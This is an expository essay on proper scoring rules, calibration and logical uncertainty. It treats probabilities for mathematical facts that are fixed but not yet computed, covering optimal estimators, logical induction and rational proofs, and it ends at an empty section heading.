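# Scoring rules for probability reports on facts that are fixed but not yet computed

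## Scoring rules, calibration and questions nobody has computed

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalizes a forecaster according to the probability they stated and the correct answer. The early examples came from meteorology and mostly concerned rain. The same formulas can score probabilities for mathematical questions, whose answers were fixed before anyone asked, but this raises a difficulty that does not arise with rain.

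The definition of pi fixes its 10^100th decimal digit, but Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, expects most readers to be unsure of it and to give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, supposes we also know that the digit is odd. The probability then seems to spread evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so 7 gets 1/5. MacFie stresses that nothing about the digit is random and that the uncertainty belongs to the person reasoning. The support for 1/5 is rather thin. It comes from symmetry, since nothing the person knows favours one odd digit over another, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

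The probability a person should report also depends on what they have computed or looked up. People have computed the trillionth decimal digit of pi, and it is 2. Someone who has looked it up should give "the trillionth digit is odd" a probability near 0, but not exactly 0, because the source could contain a misprint. Someone who has not looked should say about 1/2. The two may agree on every axiom and definition, but only one of them knows the result of a long computation.

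A question is determinate if logic or a known computation already fixes its answer. It is uncomputed if the forecaster has not worked out the answer before reporting, because that would take too much computation.

### Three ways to check an answer

A payer also needs something to compare the forecast with, so someone must be able to establish the answer later or test the forecast against a random sample. The 10^100th digit of pi is a good example for thinking about belief, but it can't be used for payment. The known methods for computing a far digit take at least roughly as many steps as the digit's position, and no machine anyone could build would finish 10^100 steps.

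Sometimes expense is the only obstacle to checking a forecast. A payer can take a forecast today about a digit trillions of places into a number, run the computation next month and pay the forecaster then. The forecast is worth buying if it comes sooner or costs less than the computation.

Other answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes into a 600-digit number and asks whether it has a prime factor ending in 7. Other people may be unable to answer, but once someone hands over the factors, the payer can multiply them, run a fast primality test on each and read off the last digits. Complexity theorists call this kind of evidence a witness. A payer who picked the primes has the witness from the start, which makes factoring a convenient source of test questions. For some questions, only one of the two possible answers is known to always have a short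 witness. If some way of setting a logical formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true, that setting is the witness, but nobody knows a type of proof that is guaranteed to be short for every formula with no such setting.

A payer can estimate some quantities by sampling. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible settings, and no known method counts the solutions quickly for every such formula, but testing one setting is easy. If the payer tests 1,000 random settings, the share that are solutions will be within about three percentage points of the true share about 95% of the time. This is a decent test of a forecast that the share is 40%, but it can't show whether the formula has a million solutions or none, because the sample would almost never include any of the million.

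### Rules that reward the honest probability

Paying a forecaster the probability they gave to the correct answer can reward them for overstating their confidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. On average, reporting these probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while claiming to be certain of sun earns 0.7.

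Let p be the forecaster's own probability that a statement is true, q the probability the forecaster reports, and y the answer, 1 for true and 0 for false. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected payment, calculated with p, is highest only when q = p. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper allows other reports to tie with q = p, so even a flat fee is proper. Such ties can be bad. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives zero–one loss as the borderline example. This loss depends only on which side of 1/2 the report falls, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does equally well by reporting 0.51.

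The Brier loss is (q − y)², and lower is better. A forecaster who believes p expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report q does not affect p(1 − p), the loss from being unsure, which is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. The remaining term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss. Small departures from honesty add little loss; a report that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 on average.

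The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and higher is better. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive below p and negative above it, so the only maximum is again at q = p.

Compare the absolute loss |q − y|, which looks like the more natural measure of error. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q. A straight line has its lowest point at one end. So, as *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets as an exercise, the best report is 1 whenever p is above 1/2 and 0 whenever p is below it. For the statement that the far digit of pi is 7, with p = 0.2, the expected results are these:

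| Report q | Absolute loss (lower is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | minus infinity |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.545 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Under absolute loss, a forecaster whose probability is 0.2 and one whose probability is 0.45 would both report 0, so the payer could not tell them apart.

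Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the squared loss to stop this sort of gaming. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters often found it easier to study the scoring scheme than the weather. I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the Lisp programming language, gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled a set-up in which someone pays a weatherman for advice and wants to hear his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy also wanted the payment to motivate the weatherman to run experiments that cost him something. The same problem arises when the experiment is a computation.

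Leonard Savage tied scoring rules to the theory of personal probability in 1971, and a method for constructing them bears his name. Neyman explains it geometrically. The method starts with any curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upward throughout. The curve's height at p is the payment that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. If a forecaster reports q, the tangent to the curve at q sets the payments. Its height at 1 is the payment if the statement is true, and its height at 0 is the payment if it is false. A forecaster who believes p and reports q therefore expects a payment equal to the tangent's height at p. Because the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at q, the forecaster maximizes the expected payment by reporting p. The curve 1 − p(1 − p) produces the Brier reward, which is 1 minus the Brier loss.

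There are thus infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The Brier loss and the logarithmic score differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose one forecaster gives a statement one chance in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and the statement is true. Their Brier losses differ by about 0.002, while their logarithmic scores are roughly −6.9 and −13.8. People are often nearly sure about mathematical claims, so someone paying for forecasts who cares about such differences has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. However, a single report of 0 for a true statement gives a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

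### Calibration and resolution

Strict propriety concerns one report and one belief. Over many reports, a payer can also check how often the statements are true. A forecaster is calibrated if these frequencies match the stated probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements given 70% are true. Resolution is how well the reports separate true statements from false ones.

A forecaster can easily be calibrated with no resolution. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime. Someone who reports a 25% probability of being prime for every number in this set is perfectly calibrated over it, but their reports don't help distinguish the primes from the other numbers. Their average Brier loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

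Suppose a second forecaster looks at the last digit of each number. Forty of the hundred numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and 23 of those are prime. Among the other sixty, only 2 and 5 are prime. Reports of 57.5% for the first group and about 3.3% for the second are also perfectly calibrated, and the average loss drops to about 0.117. A trivial amount of computation has added some resolution. Testing each number properly would reduce the loss to 0. A forecaster who reports 0 for every prime and 1 for every other number also separates primes from non-primes perfectly, but has very poor calibration and suffers the largest possible loss.

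Brier gave a similar example in which it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the loss defined above. Under that loss, the scores would be 0.095 and 0.21.) Brier warned that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not make forecasts useful, and that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1.

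A strictly proper rule rewards both calibration and resolution, as Bröcker (2008) proved for any finite number of possible answers in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) calls resolution "refinement" and measures it by the loss that would remain after replacing each report with the observed frequency among the statements that received it. This replacement would not lower the last-digit forecaster's loss, so the whole 0.117 is refinement loss, and only a better way of sorting the numbers would reduce it.

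### The trouble with a settled answer

The derivations above started from p, the forecaster's own probability, and assumed that a sensible forecaster could have one. Under ordinary probability theory, that assumption fails for the digit of pi. The theory assigns probability 1 to whatever follows from what a person already accepts. Either "the digit is 7" or its negation follows from the definition of pi, so the statement's probability must be 1 or 0, and a probability of 1/5 violates the rules. The theory describes a reasoner who already sees every consequence of every belief, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. Even routine Bayesian updating relies on logical omniscience. Bloom and Demski note in *Logical Uncertainty* that updating needs the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis, and hence knowledge of what the hypothesis implies.

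Savage saw the problem in his own theory. He observed that a person made to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, though this would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this passage and replied that the difficulty was entirely general.

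Scoring does not solve this problem, at least not with one question. If the digit is 7, a report of q has a Brier loss of (1 − q)², so 1/5 loses 0.64 and 1 loses nothing. If the digit is something else, the loss is q², and 0 would have been the better report. Either way, the careful forecaster does worse than someone who makes a confident guess and is right. Strict propriety gives a person who believes 1/5 a reason to report 1/5, but no reason to believe it. A person who believes 90% on a whim has just as good a reason to report 90%.

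Rain differs from the digit, even though in hindsight 100% was the best forecast for a wet day, because tomorrow's rain may depend on things that no one can observe today. Nothing unobservable determines the digit. Ten one-line programs, each printing a different digit, include one that prints the correct answer, and people just don't know which one it is. MacFie therefore holds that one cannot meaningfully discuss uncertainty about a problem with a single input, since the best output is obviously the true answer. If 1/5 is a better report than 90%, something besides this one digit must make it better, such as the other questions that the same method would have to answer (average-case scoring) or the way beliefs improve with more computing time (logical induction).

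## What makes a probability right when the answer is already fixed

Early proposals required less of the reasoner than ordinary probability theory does. Hacking suggested in 1967 that a person's probabilities need only respect the implications the person has recognized. I. J. Good used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, such as a chess player's estimate of winning while analysing a position. Russell and Subramanian (1995) recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Good also distinguished perfect "type I" rationality from a "type II" that allows for the time and effort thinking takes. In 2004 Haim Gaifman applied the laws of probability only within a limited set of sentences. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane kept the laws and measured how badly a person breaks them by the sure loss a bookmaker could inflict, relative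 to the stakes.

These proposals allow a probability of 20% that the far digit of pi is 7, but most of them equally allow 90%. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) object that proposals like Hacking's leave open what probability to assign before anyone has found the proof. Measuring the sure loss doesn't help with a single question either, because it again favors the lucky guess. If the digit is 7, a bookmaker who buys a one-dollar bet on it for 20 cents is certain to gain 80 cents, while one who pays 90 cents gains only 10, so the person who reported 90% loses less.

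Later work judges the method that produced the probability. The two main ways to do this are to average the method's score over a class of questions and to follow its reports through an infinite sequence of questions.

### Averaging over a class of questions

MacFie represents a forecaster as a function that takes any question from an infinite class, such as "is N prime?" for every N, and returns a probability. A program that prints one stored answer no longer gets a perfect score on such a class.

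A scoring method must then combine the losses on different questions into one figure. Computer scientists often judge an algorithm by its worst input, but MacFie points out that worst-case scoring makes a constant report of 1/2 optimal unless someone can solve the whole problem exactly. Reporting 1/2 every time gives a Brier loss of 0.25 on each question. A predictor whose worst loss is below 0.25 must be on the correct side of 1/2 on every question, so rounding its reports to 0 or 1 would solve the problem exactly. Without an exact solution, a forecaster would therefore get no credit under worst-case scoring for knowing that only about one in seven odd numbers near a million is prime.

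MacFie judges a predictor by its expected loss, which is its average loss over questions drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A predictor is feasible if it stays within a fixed limit on computation, and the best predictor is the feasible one with the lowest expected loss. The limit is usually polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

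MacFie also assumes that whoever compares the predictors can reason without limit. Otherwise the analyst would be uncertain about which predictor is best, and would need a theory of that uncertainty too. This assumption has a real drawback, because a question may have a best feasible report that no forecaster bound by the limit can recognize as the best.

### Is a random odd number near one million prime?

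Suppose a payer draws an odd number at random from those near one million and asks whether it is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in 13.8 whole numbers of this size is prime (13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million). No even number of this size is prime, so the share among odd numbers is twice as high, about 0.145. A forecaster who does no further work should report 0.145 every time and expect a Brier loss of 0.145 × 0.855, or about 0.124.

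Now let the forecaster test whether 3 or 5 divides the number. One of them divides 7 out of every 15 odd numbers, and the forecaster reports 0 for those. All the primes are among the remaining 8/15, so the report for these numbers rises to 0.145 × 15/8, about 0.271. The expected loss is 8/15 × 0.271 × 0.729, or about 0.105. Further division continues the pattern:

| Work done on each number | Reports | Expected Brier loss |
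|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 0.124 |
| Division by 3 and 5 | 0 or 0.271 | 0.105 |
| Division by every odd prime up to 31 | 0 or 0.474 | 0.076 |
| Division by every odd prime up to 97 | 0 or 0.602 | 0.058 |
| Division by every odd prime below 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Neither 3 nor 5 divides 999,983, for example, so the forecaster in the second row reports 0.271 for it. The report loses 0.53 because the number is prime. A forecaster who calls every number prime loses nothing here, but loses 0.855 on average. No method that looks only at divisibility by 3 and 5 has a lower expected loss than reporting 0 when either divides the number and 0.271 when neither does. In this sense 0.271 is the right report for 999,983, and the method gives the same report for every other number that neither 3 nor 5 divides.

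*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with a bet of the same kind. A car passes with the plate number 7614829, and a friend, evidently guessing, offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so a rough calculation puts the chance that it is prime at 22% (24% without intermediate rounding). At 10 to 1, betting on prime is worthwhile if that chance is above 9%, so Kosoy accepts. The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099, and Kosoy loses. Accepting was still sensible for someone doing mental arithmetic, because the same policy would make money over many such plates.

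### Estimators that no fast program beats

Kosoy's theory, which a later version credits to Alexander Appel as well, generalizes the example. Let x be a question, f(x) its answer (1 or 0), and m(x) whatever the forecaster can find out about x, such as whether 3 or 5 divides it. The forecaster's report can depend on x only through m(x). Among all such reports, the one with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional expectation

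P(x) = E[f(x′) | m(x′) = m(x)],

where x′ is a random question from the same distribution. In words, the forecaster reports the share of true answers among the questions that look the same. This is strict propriety again, with the share of true answers in each group of look-alike questions in place of the forecaster's own probability.

A real program doesn't have a fixed list of clues. It can look for any clue that its running time allows. Kosoy therefore drops m and keeps the property of having the least error. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

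E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here k measures the size of the questions, and ε(k) is an allowance that may depend on Q but must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², or any higher power of 1/k. (Kosoy also studies looser allowances.) Without the allowance the definition would be useless, because a program can always store the answers to finitely many questions and beat P on those questions.

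Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, Kosoy proves that they are calibrated: of the questions whose reports fall between a and b, the share that are true is also between a and b, up to an error that vanishes as the questions grow in size. The reports for two mutually exclusive statements add up to an optimal report for "one or the other". Dividing the report for "A and B" by the report for B gives an optimal conditional probability, as long as B is not too rare. Kosoy also proves that any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ by an amount that becomes negligible on average. So for a given set of questions, distribution and limit on computation, there is essentially one right way to report when the questions are large, with rare exceptions.

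Cryptography has a case where the right report is 1/2. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. They can use such a function to build a yes-or-no question about its input that no fast program, given the output, can answer noticeably better than by tossing a coin. If the function never gives two inputs the same output, the output fully determines the answer, but always reporting 1/2 is still optimal for a fast program.

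Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is usually very hard, because it requires proving that no fast program does better. Kosoy avoids this difficulty for problems, such as factoring, where one can quickly generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The estimator generates many solved examples, runs every sufficiently short program on them, and answers the new question with the program that had the smallest total squared error on the examples. Kosoy proves that this estimator is optimal under one of the looser allowances.

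Squared error does not rule out serious mistakes near 0 and 1. An optimal estimator can report 0 for a few true statements, because rare mistakes barely affect the average. Kosoy mentions the logarithmic score as a possible repair, since it gives an infinite penalty for even one such report. But he says it creates other difficulties, and he doesn't pursue it.

### Who chooses the class?

The right report depends on the distribution of questions, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the payer draws a random prime half the time and a random odd composite the other half. A forecaster who tests only for divisibility by 3 and 5 should then report about 0.69 for 999,983, instead of the earlier 0.271, although the number and the computation are the same. This dependence on the chosen distribution can make probabilities for mathematical statements seem subjective.

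MacFie accepts much of this and lists the choice of class as one source of subjectivity. The problem is worst for famous conjectures. Kurt Gödel considered the claim that, for each n, a nonzero digit occurs between the n-th and n²-th digits of pi. He said its probability approaches 1 as people verify it for larger and larger n. But this is a single statement, and whatever class we put it in, a program can store its truth value without scoring worse on the other questions. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 that shows Goldbach's conjecture to be true with probability above 0.99999. It is hard to see what class of questions would give that number meaning.

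For less exotic questions, a theorem of Kosoy's removes much of the worry. An optimal estimator stays optimal when someone reweights the questions, provided that the weights are bounded and a feasible program can compute them. The allowance grows if the new weights favour rare questions. If some feasible program Q did clearly better than an optimal estimator P on numbers ending in 3, then a program that used Q on those numbers and P on all others would also be feasible. It would beat P on the original distribution, so P would not have been optimal. A payer can therefore ask more often about numbers ending in 3, or about numbers with many repeated digits, and the same reports remain right.

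The payer who picks primes half the time is different, because this payer selects by a property that the forecaster cannot compute. Being asked about a number is then evidence about whether it is prime, and a report that ignored this evidence would be worse. So the objection matters mainly when the payer has more computing power or knowledge than the forecaster. The payer can address this by announcing how it draws the questions. In this example, the forecaster who tests only for divisibility by 3 and 5 represents forecasters facing harder problems, since primality can be tested in polynomial time and so has a perfect estimator in Kosoy's theory.

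This doesn't justify a probability of 0.99999 for Goldbach's conjecture, and Kosoy doesn't claim that it does. Kosoy finds it much less clear that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled with a known amount of computation, but nobody knows how long a bet on odd perfect numbers would have to stay open, or whether it could ever be settled.

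### Prices for every sentence

Logical induction doesn't need a distribution of questions, and it also covers conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues divide time into days. Each day, a slow but reliable proof search adds theorems to a list, and a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner must buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is a program that reads the history of prices and places orders, and on day n it may use time polynomial in n.

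On any day many sentences are still open, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every way consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days and all these valuations, its net worth never falls below some fixed floor but has no upper limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

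Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day can lose at most $4.50 before the proof arrives. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the reasoner by gaining 50 cents on each new share without any risk. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it is provable that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither is provable alone. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10.

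The idea comes from the Dutch book argument for ordinary probability theory, in which a person with inconsistent probabilities accepts a set of bets that is bound to lose. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that this argument sets too high a standard. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. The standard becomes reasonable when the bookmaker is restricted to fast programs, though the reasoner still has to learn any pattern that a fast program could use against it.

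A computable procedure can satisfy the criterion. The construction runs through all the polynomial-time traders, caps what each can lose, adds up their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, however the open sentences turn out. To make sure that such prices exist, the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Between a price at which the traders buy and one at which they sell, there is then a price at which they do neither. (This also copes with sentences about the reasoner's own prices.)

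### Calibration and the digits of pi

Calibration follows from the criterion, although it isn't part of the definition. Take a sequence of provable or disprovable sentences that a fast program can generate, and look at the price of the n-th sentence on day n. Suppose this price is between 0.75 and 0.85 infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the fraction of true sentences among those priced in this interval converges, its limit is also between 0.75 and 0.85. (Sentences with prices close to the ends of the interval count only partly.) If the fraction had converged to 0.95, a trader could have profited by buying shares in all of these sentences.

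The share of true sentences may never settle. Suppose sentences come in groups of one, ten, a hundred, a thousand, and so on. Each group has its own far digit of pi, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. But if the group of a thousand comes out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next ten thousand come out false, the share drops to 10% or less. For sequences like this, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the share keeps coming back arbitrarily close to the stated interval, so a reasoner can report the right probabilities and still look badly miscalibrated most of the time.

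Garrabrant and colleagues have a stronger result for sentences far enough apart that a fast program can work out the earlier answers before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next sentence. In that case, the average difference between probability and truth value goes to zero. Another theorem shows that the reasoner still assigns a probability near 50% to each sentence in the growing groups, as long as the digits are hard to predict.

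The theorem on pseudorandom sequences comes closest to answering Savage's puzzle about the remote digit of pi. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no fast method, even one that uses the reasoner's own prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the frequency of true sentences differs from p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th sentence on day n then converges to p. Their example asks whether certain digits of pi are 7, at positions that grow too fast for the proof search to keep up. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the prices approach 10 cents. If the reasoner kept the price at 15 cents, traders could profit by selling at that price and paying out 10 cents on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, so the 10% is conditional on that assumption.

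All of these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. One could set every price to zero on day 23, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the price of any single sentence on any single day. The theorems also give no useful bound on how long one must wait for good prices. The inventors call their algorithm's account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no usable estimate of the computation a task would need.

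### How the two answers differ

Averaging and logical induction both compare a forecaster with rivals whose computation is limited, and the main theorems of both concern only large questions or late days. They give different results on the digits of pi. Suppose the only question of each size k is whether the 2^k-th decimal digit is a 7. One program always reports 0 and another always reports 1, so for every k one of them has a loss of zero. Under averaging, an optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both programs for every k, so it must be almost perfect. If the digits are hard to compute, no optimal estimator exists. Kosoy proves a general version of this result. The same problem arises with a single question, because one of the two constant programs always answers it perfectly.

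A logical inductor avoids the problem because each rival has to make money over the whole sequence. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, neither always buying nor always selling at 10 cents makes money. The averaging approach can also give 10%, but only if the payer draws the position at random from a large range, so that there are many questions of each size.

Logical induction has wider coverage, and it weakens the objection about the choice of class. A sentence such as "999,983 is prime" belongs to countless sequences, but nobody needs to choose among them, because a logical inductor must eventually do well on all those that a fast program can write down. This guarantee applies only in the long run, so two logical inductors can give Goldbach's conjecture very different probabilities today without either one violating the logical induction criterion.

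The averaging approach seems more useful for a payer, who can draw a thousand questions, score two forecasters on them and see which has the lower average loss. But no finite record of prices can show that a forecaster fails the logical induction criterion.

### Learning from rewards alone

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions and rewards, which is closer to the position of a paid forecaster. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent's rivals are hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward in every round.

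An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the running total of reward minus promise in those tests must fall without limit. Roughly, the agent may keep ignoring a hypothesis that promises more only if the rewards in its tests have fallen short of what the hypothesis promised.

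Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with binary digits of pi. In round t, one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount x. Requiring only that estimates not exceed rewards on average does very little, since an agent could always bet on the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. Now add a hypothesis that always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. That option always pays x, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Then add hypotheses that recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2. If the digits are unpredictable, betting on them pays at least the promised amount on average, so in the limit the estimate must also be at least 1/2. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent has to earn the larger of x and 1/2. This requires betting on the digit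 when x is below 1/2 and taking the known amount when x is above it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this strategy earns an average of 0.625 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking the known amount.

The same theory applies to scored reports. For example, the agent's options in round t could be the reports 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for the statement that the 2^t-th decimal digit of pi is 7, with the Brier reward as its payoff. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and the agent can't predict which, reporting 0.1 earns 0.91 on average, and any other fixed report q earns (q − 0.1)² less. A theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues about options with unpredictable payoffs then implies that the agent earns at least 0.91 per round in the long run, which requires reporting 0.1 in nearly every round. The reward therefore gives a forecaster who might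 have started at 90% a reason to move to 10%, which strict propriety could not do for a single report.

Such agents can be built by holding an auction in every round. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the agent's action, pays the amount of reward it predicted and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, apart from a small allowance that lets each of them bid again from time to time. An agent that competes with every hypothesis computable within a given time bound generally needs more time than that bound allows. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this approach with Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run. Finding that program is hard in general. The auction is easy to specify, but it guarantees sensible behaviour only in the limit.

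Unlike a logical inductor, this agent is not guaranteed to give consistent probabilities to related answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" come to add up to $1 before anyone knows the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their criterion can be strengthened to guarantee this kind of consistency. In their view, no theory can tell us what odds to accept in a single bet with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture, and even their ideal agent need not start by betting 50–50 on binary digits of pi. It learns to do so, provided that someone works out each digit and pays the reward, but by round 60 the position is past 10^18, farther than anyone has computed the digits of pi.

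## Scoring an answer the payer cannot compute

All the rewards described so far depend on somebody eventually working out the answer. For some questions, a payer can reward the correct answer most highly without ever finding out whether a given answer is correct.

The method comes from complexity theory, where researchers have asked since the 1980s how a weak computer (the checker, or verifier) can rely on a strong but untrustworthy one (the prover). In a classical interactive proof, the checker questions the prover, often over many rounds, and rejects a false claim with high probability. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, replaced rejection with a payment. As Azar says in Hardesty (2012), *Algorithmic incentives*, "In this model, if you cheat, you get less money." The model assumes that the prover cares only about money, and the checker sets the payment so that the true answer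 earns the most on average.

### Paying for a count with one test

Take a logical formula with n variables. It has 2^n possible settings, and the checker wants to know how many of them make the formula true. This counting problem is called #SAT. Azar and Micali's protocol has three steps:

1. The prover reports a count, which the checker divides by 2^n to get a share q.
2. The checker then draws one setting at random and tests it. Let b be 1 if the setting makes the formula true and 0 if it does not.
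3. The checker pays 2 − 2(q − b)².

Azar and Micali write the payment in a longer form that simplifies to this one. Let p be the true share. The random setting is a solution with probability p, so the prover is in the same position as a weather forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is p. The expected payment is

2 − 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(q − p)².

Only q = p maximizes this, so the prover maximizes its expected payment only by reporting the true count. Misreporting reduces the expected payment by 2(p − q)², twice the earlier figure, because Azar and Micali use Brier's original formula, which counts the error for both outcomes. That formula ranges from −2 to 0 when its sign is reversed, so they add 2 to ensure that the prover never owes the checker money.

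The number of solutions is fixed, but the checker draws a setting at random, and the count determines the probability that this setting is a solution. A scoring rule for uncertain events can therefore reward a correct report of a mathematical fact.

Hardesty explains the idea with a lottery. Twenty people may or may not come to a party, so there are 1,048,576 possible guest lists, of which 300 satisfy a complicated set of conditions. The checker sells a ticket that pays $1,048,576 if a random list satisfies the conditions. The ticket is worth $300 on average, so a bid of $300 reveals the count. An ordinary buyer would prefer to bid less. The scoring rule removes this incentive because underreporting lowers the expected payment.

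### How little a wrong count costs

The same numbers show the method's weakness. With 20 variables and 300 solutions, p is about 0.000286. The table gives the expected loss from various wrong reports, in the protocol's own units and in dollars. The dollar figures assume that the checker multiplies every payment by a million, which makes the largest possible payment $2 million.

| Reported count | Expected loss | Loss when the top payment is $2 million |
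|---|---|---|
| 300 (correct) | 0 | $0 |
| 301 | 1.8 × 10^−12 | $0.0000018 |
| 0 | 1.6 × 10^−7 | $0.16 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 × 10^−7 | $0.89 |
| 524,288 (half of all settings) | 0.499 | about $499,000 |

A prover who reports zero without looking at the formula loses an average of 16 cents on a contract worth almost $2 million. The random setting is a solution in only about one draw in 3,500, and in all the other draws this prover earns slightly more than an honest one. For a count that is off by one to cost the prover a dollar on average, the top payment would have to be about $1.1 trillion, and each additional variable quadruples that figure. Testing a thousand random settings and paying the average score makes the payment steadier but doesn't change the expected losses.

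The incentive favors the right answer but can be too small to change anyone's behavior. Researchers measure its strength by the reward gap, the expected reward lost by giving a wrong answer instead of the right one, usually as a fraction of the largest possible payment. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, call it the utility gap and warn that a prover facing a small loss may "get lazy" and return a default answer without computing anything.

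Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming that the prover has unlimited computing power, so it always knows the answer and can count without effort. They leave open whether a payer could tell such an expert from one that has limited computing power and doesn't know the answer.

A prover that has not counted the solutions can still use the protocol, but its best report is then the expected number of solutions. Suppose it thinks there are either 300 or 500 solutions, with equal probability. Its probability that a random setting is a solution is 400/1,048,576, so its best report is 400, even though it knows that count is wrong. The report does not show how sure the prover is, so the checker cannot distinguish this estimate from a careful count of 400.

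### What kinds of questions this covers

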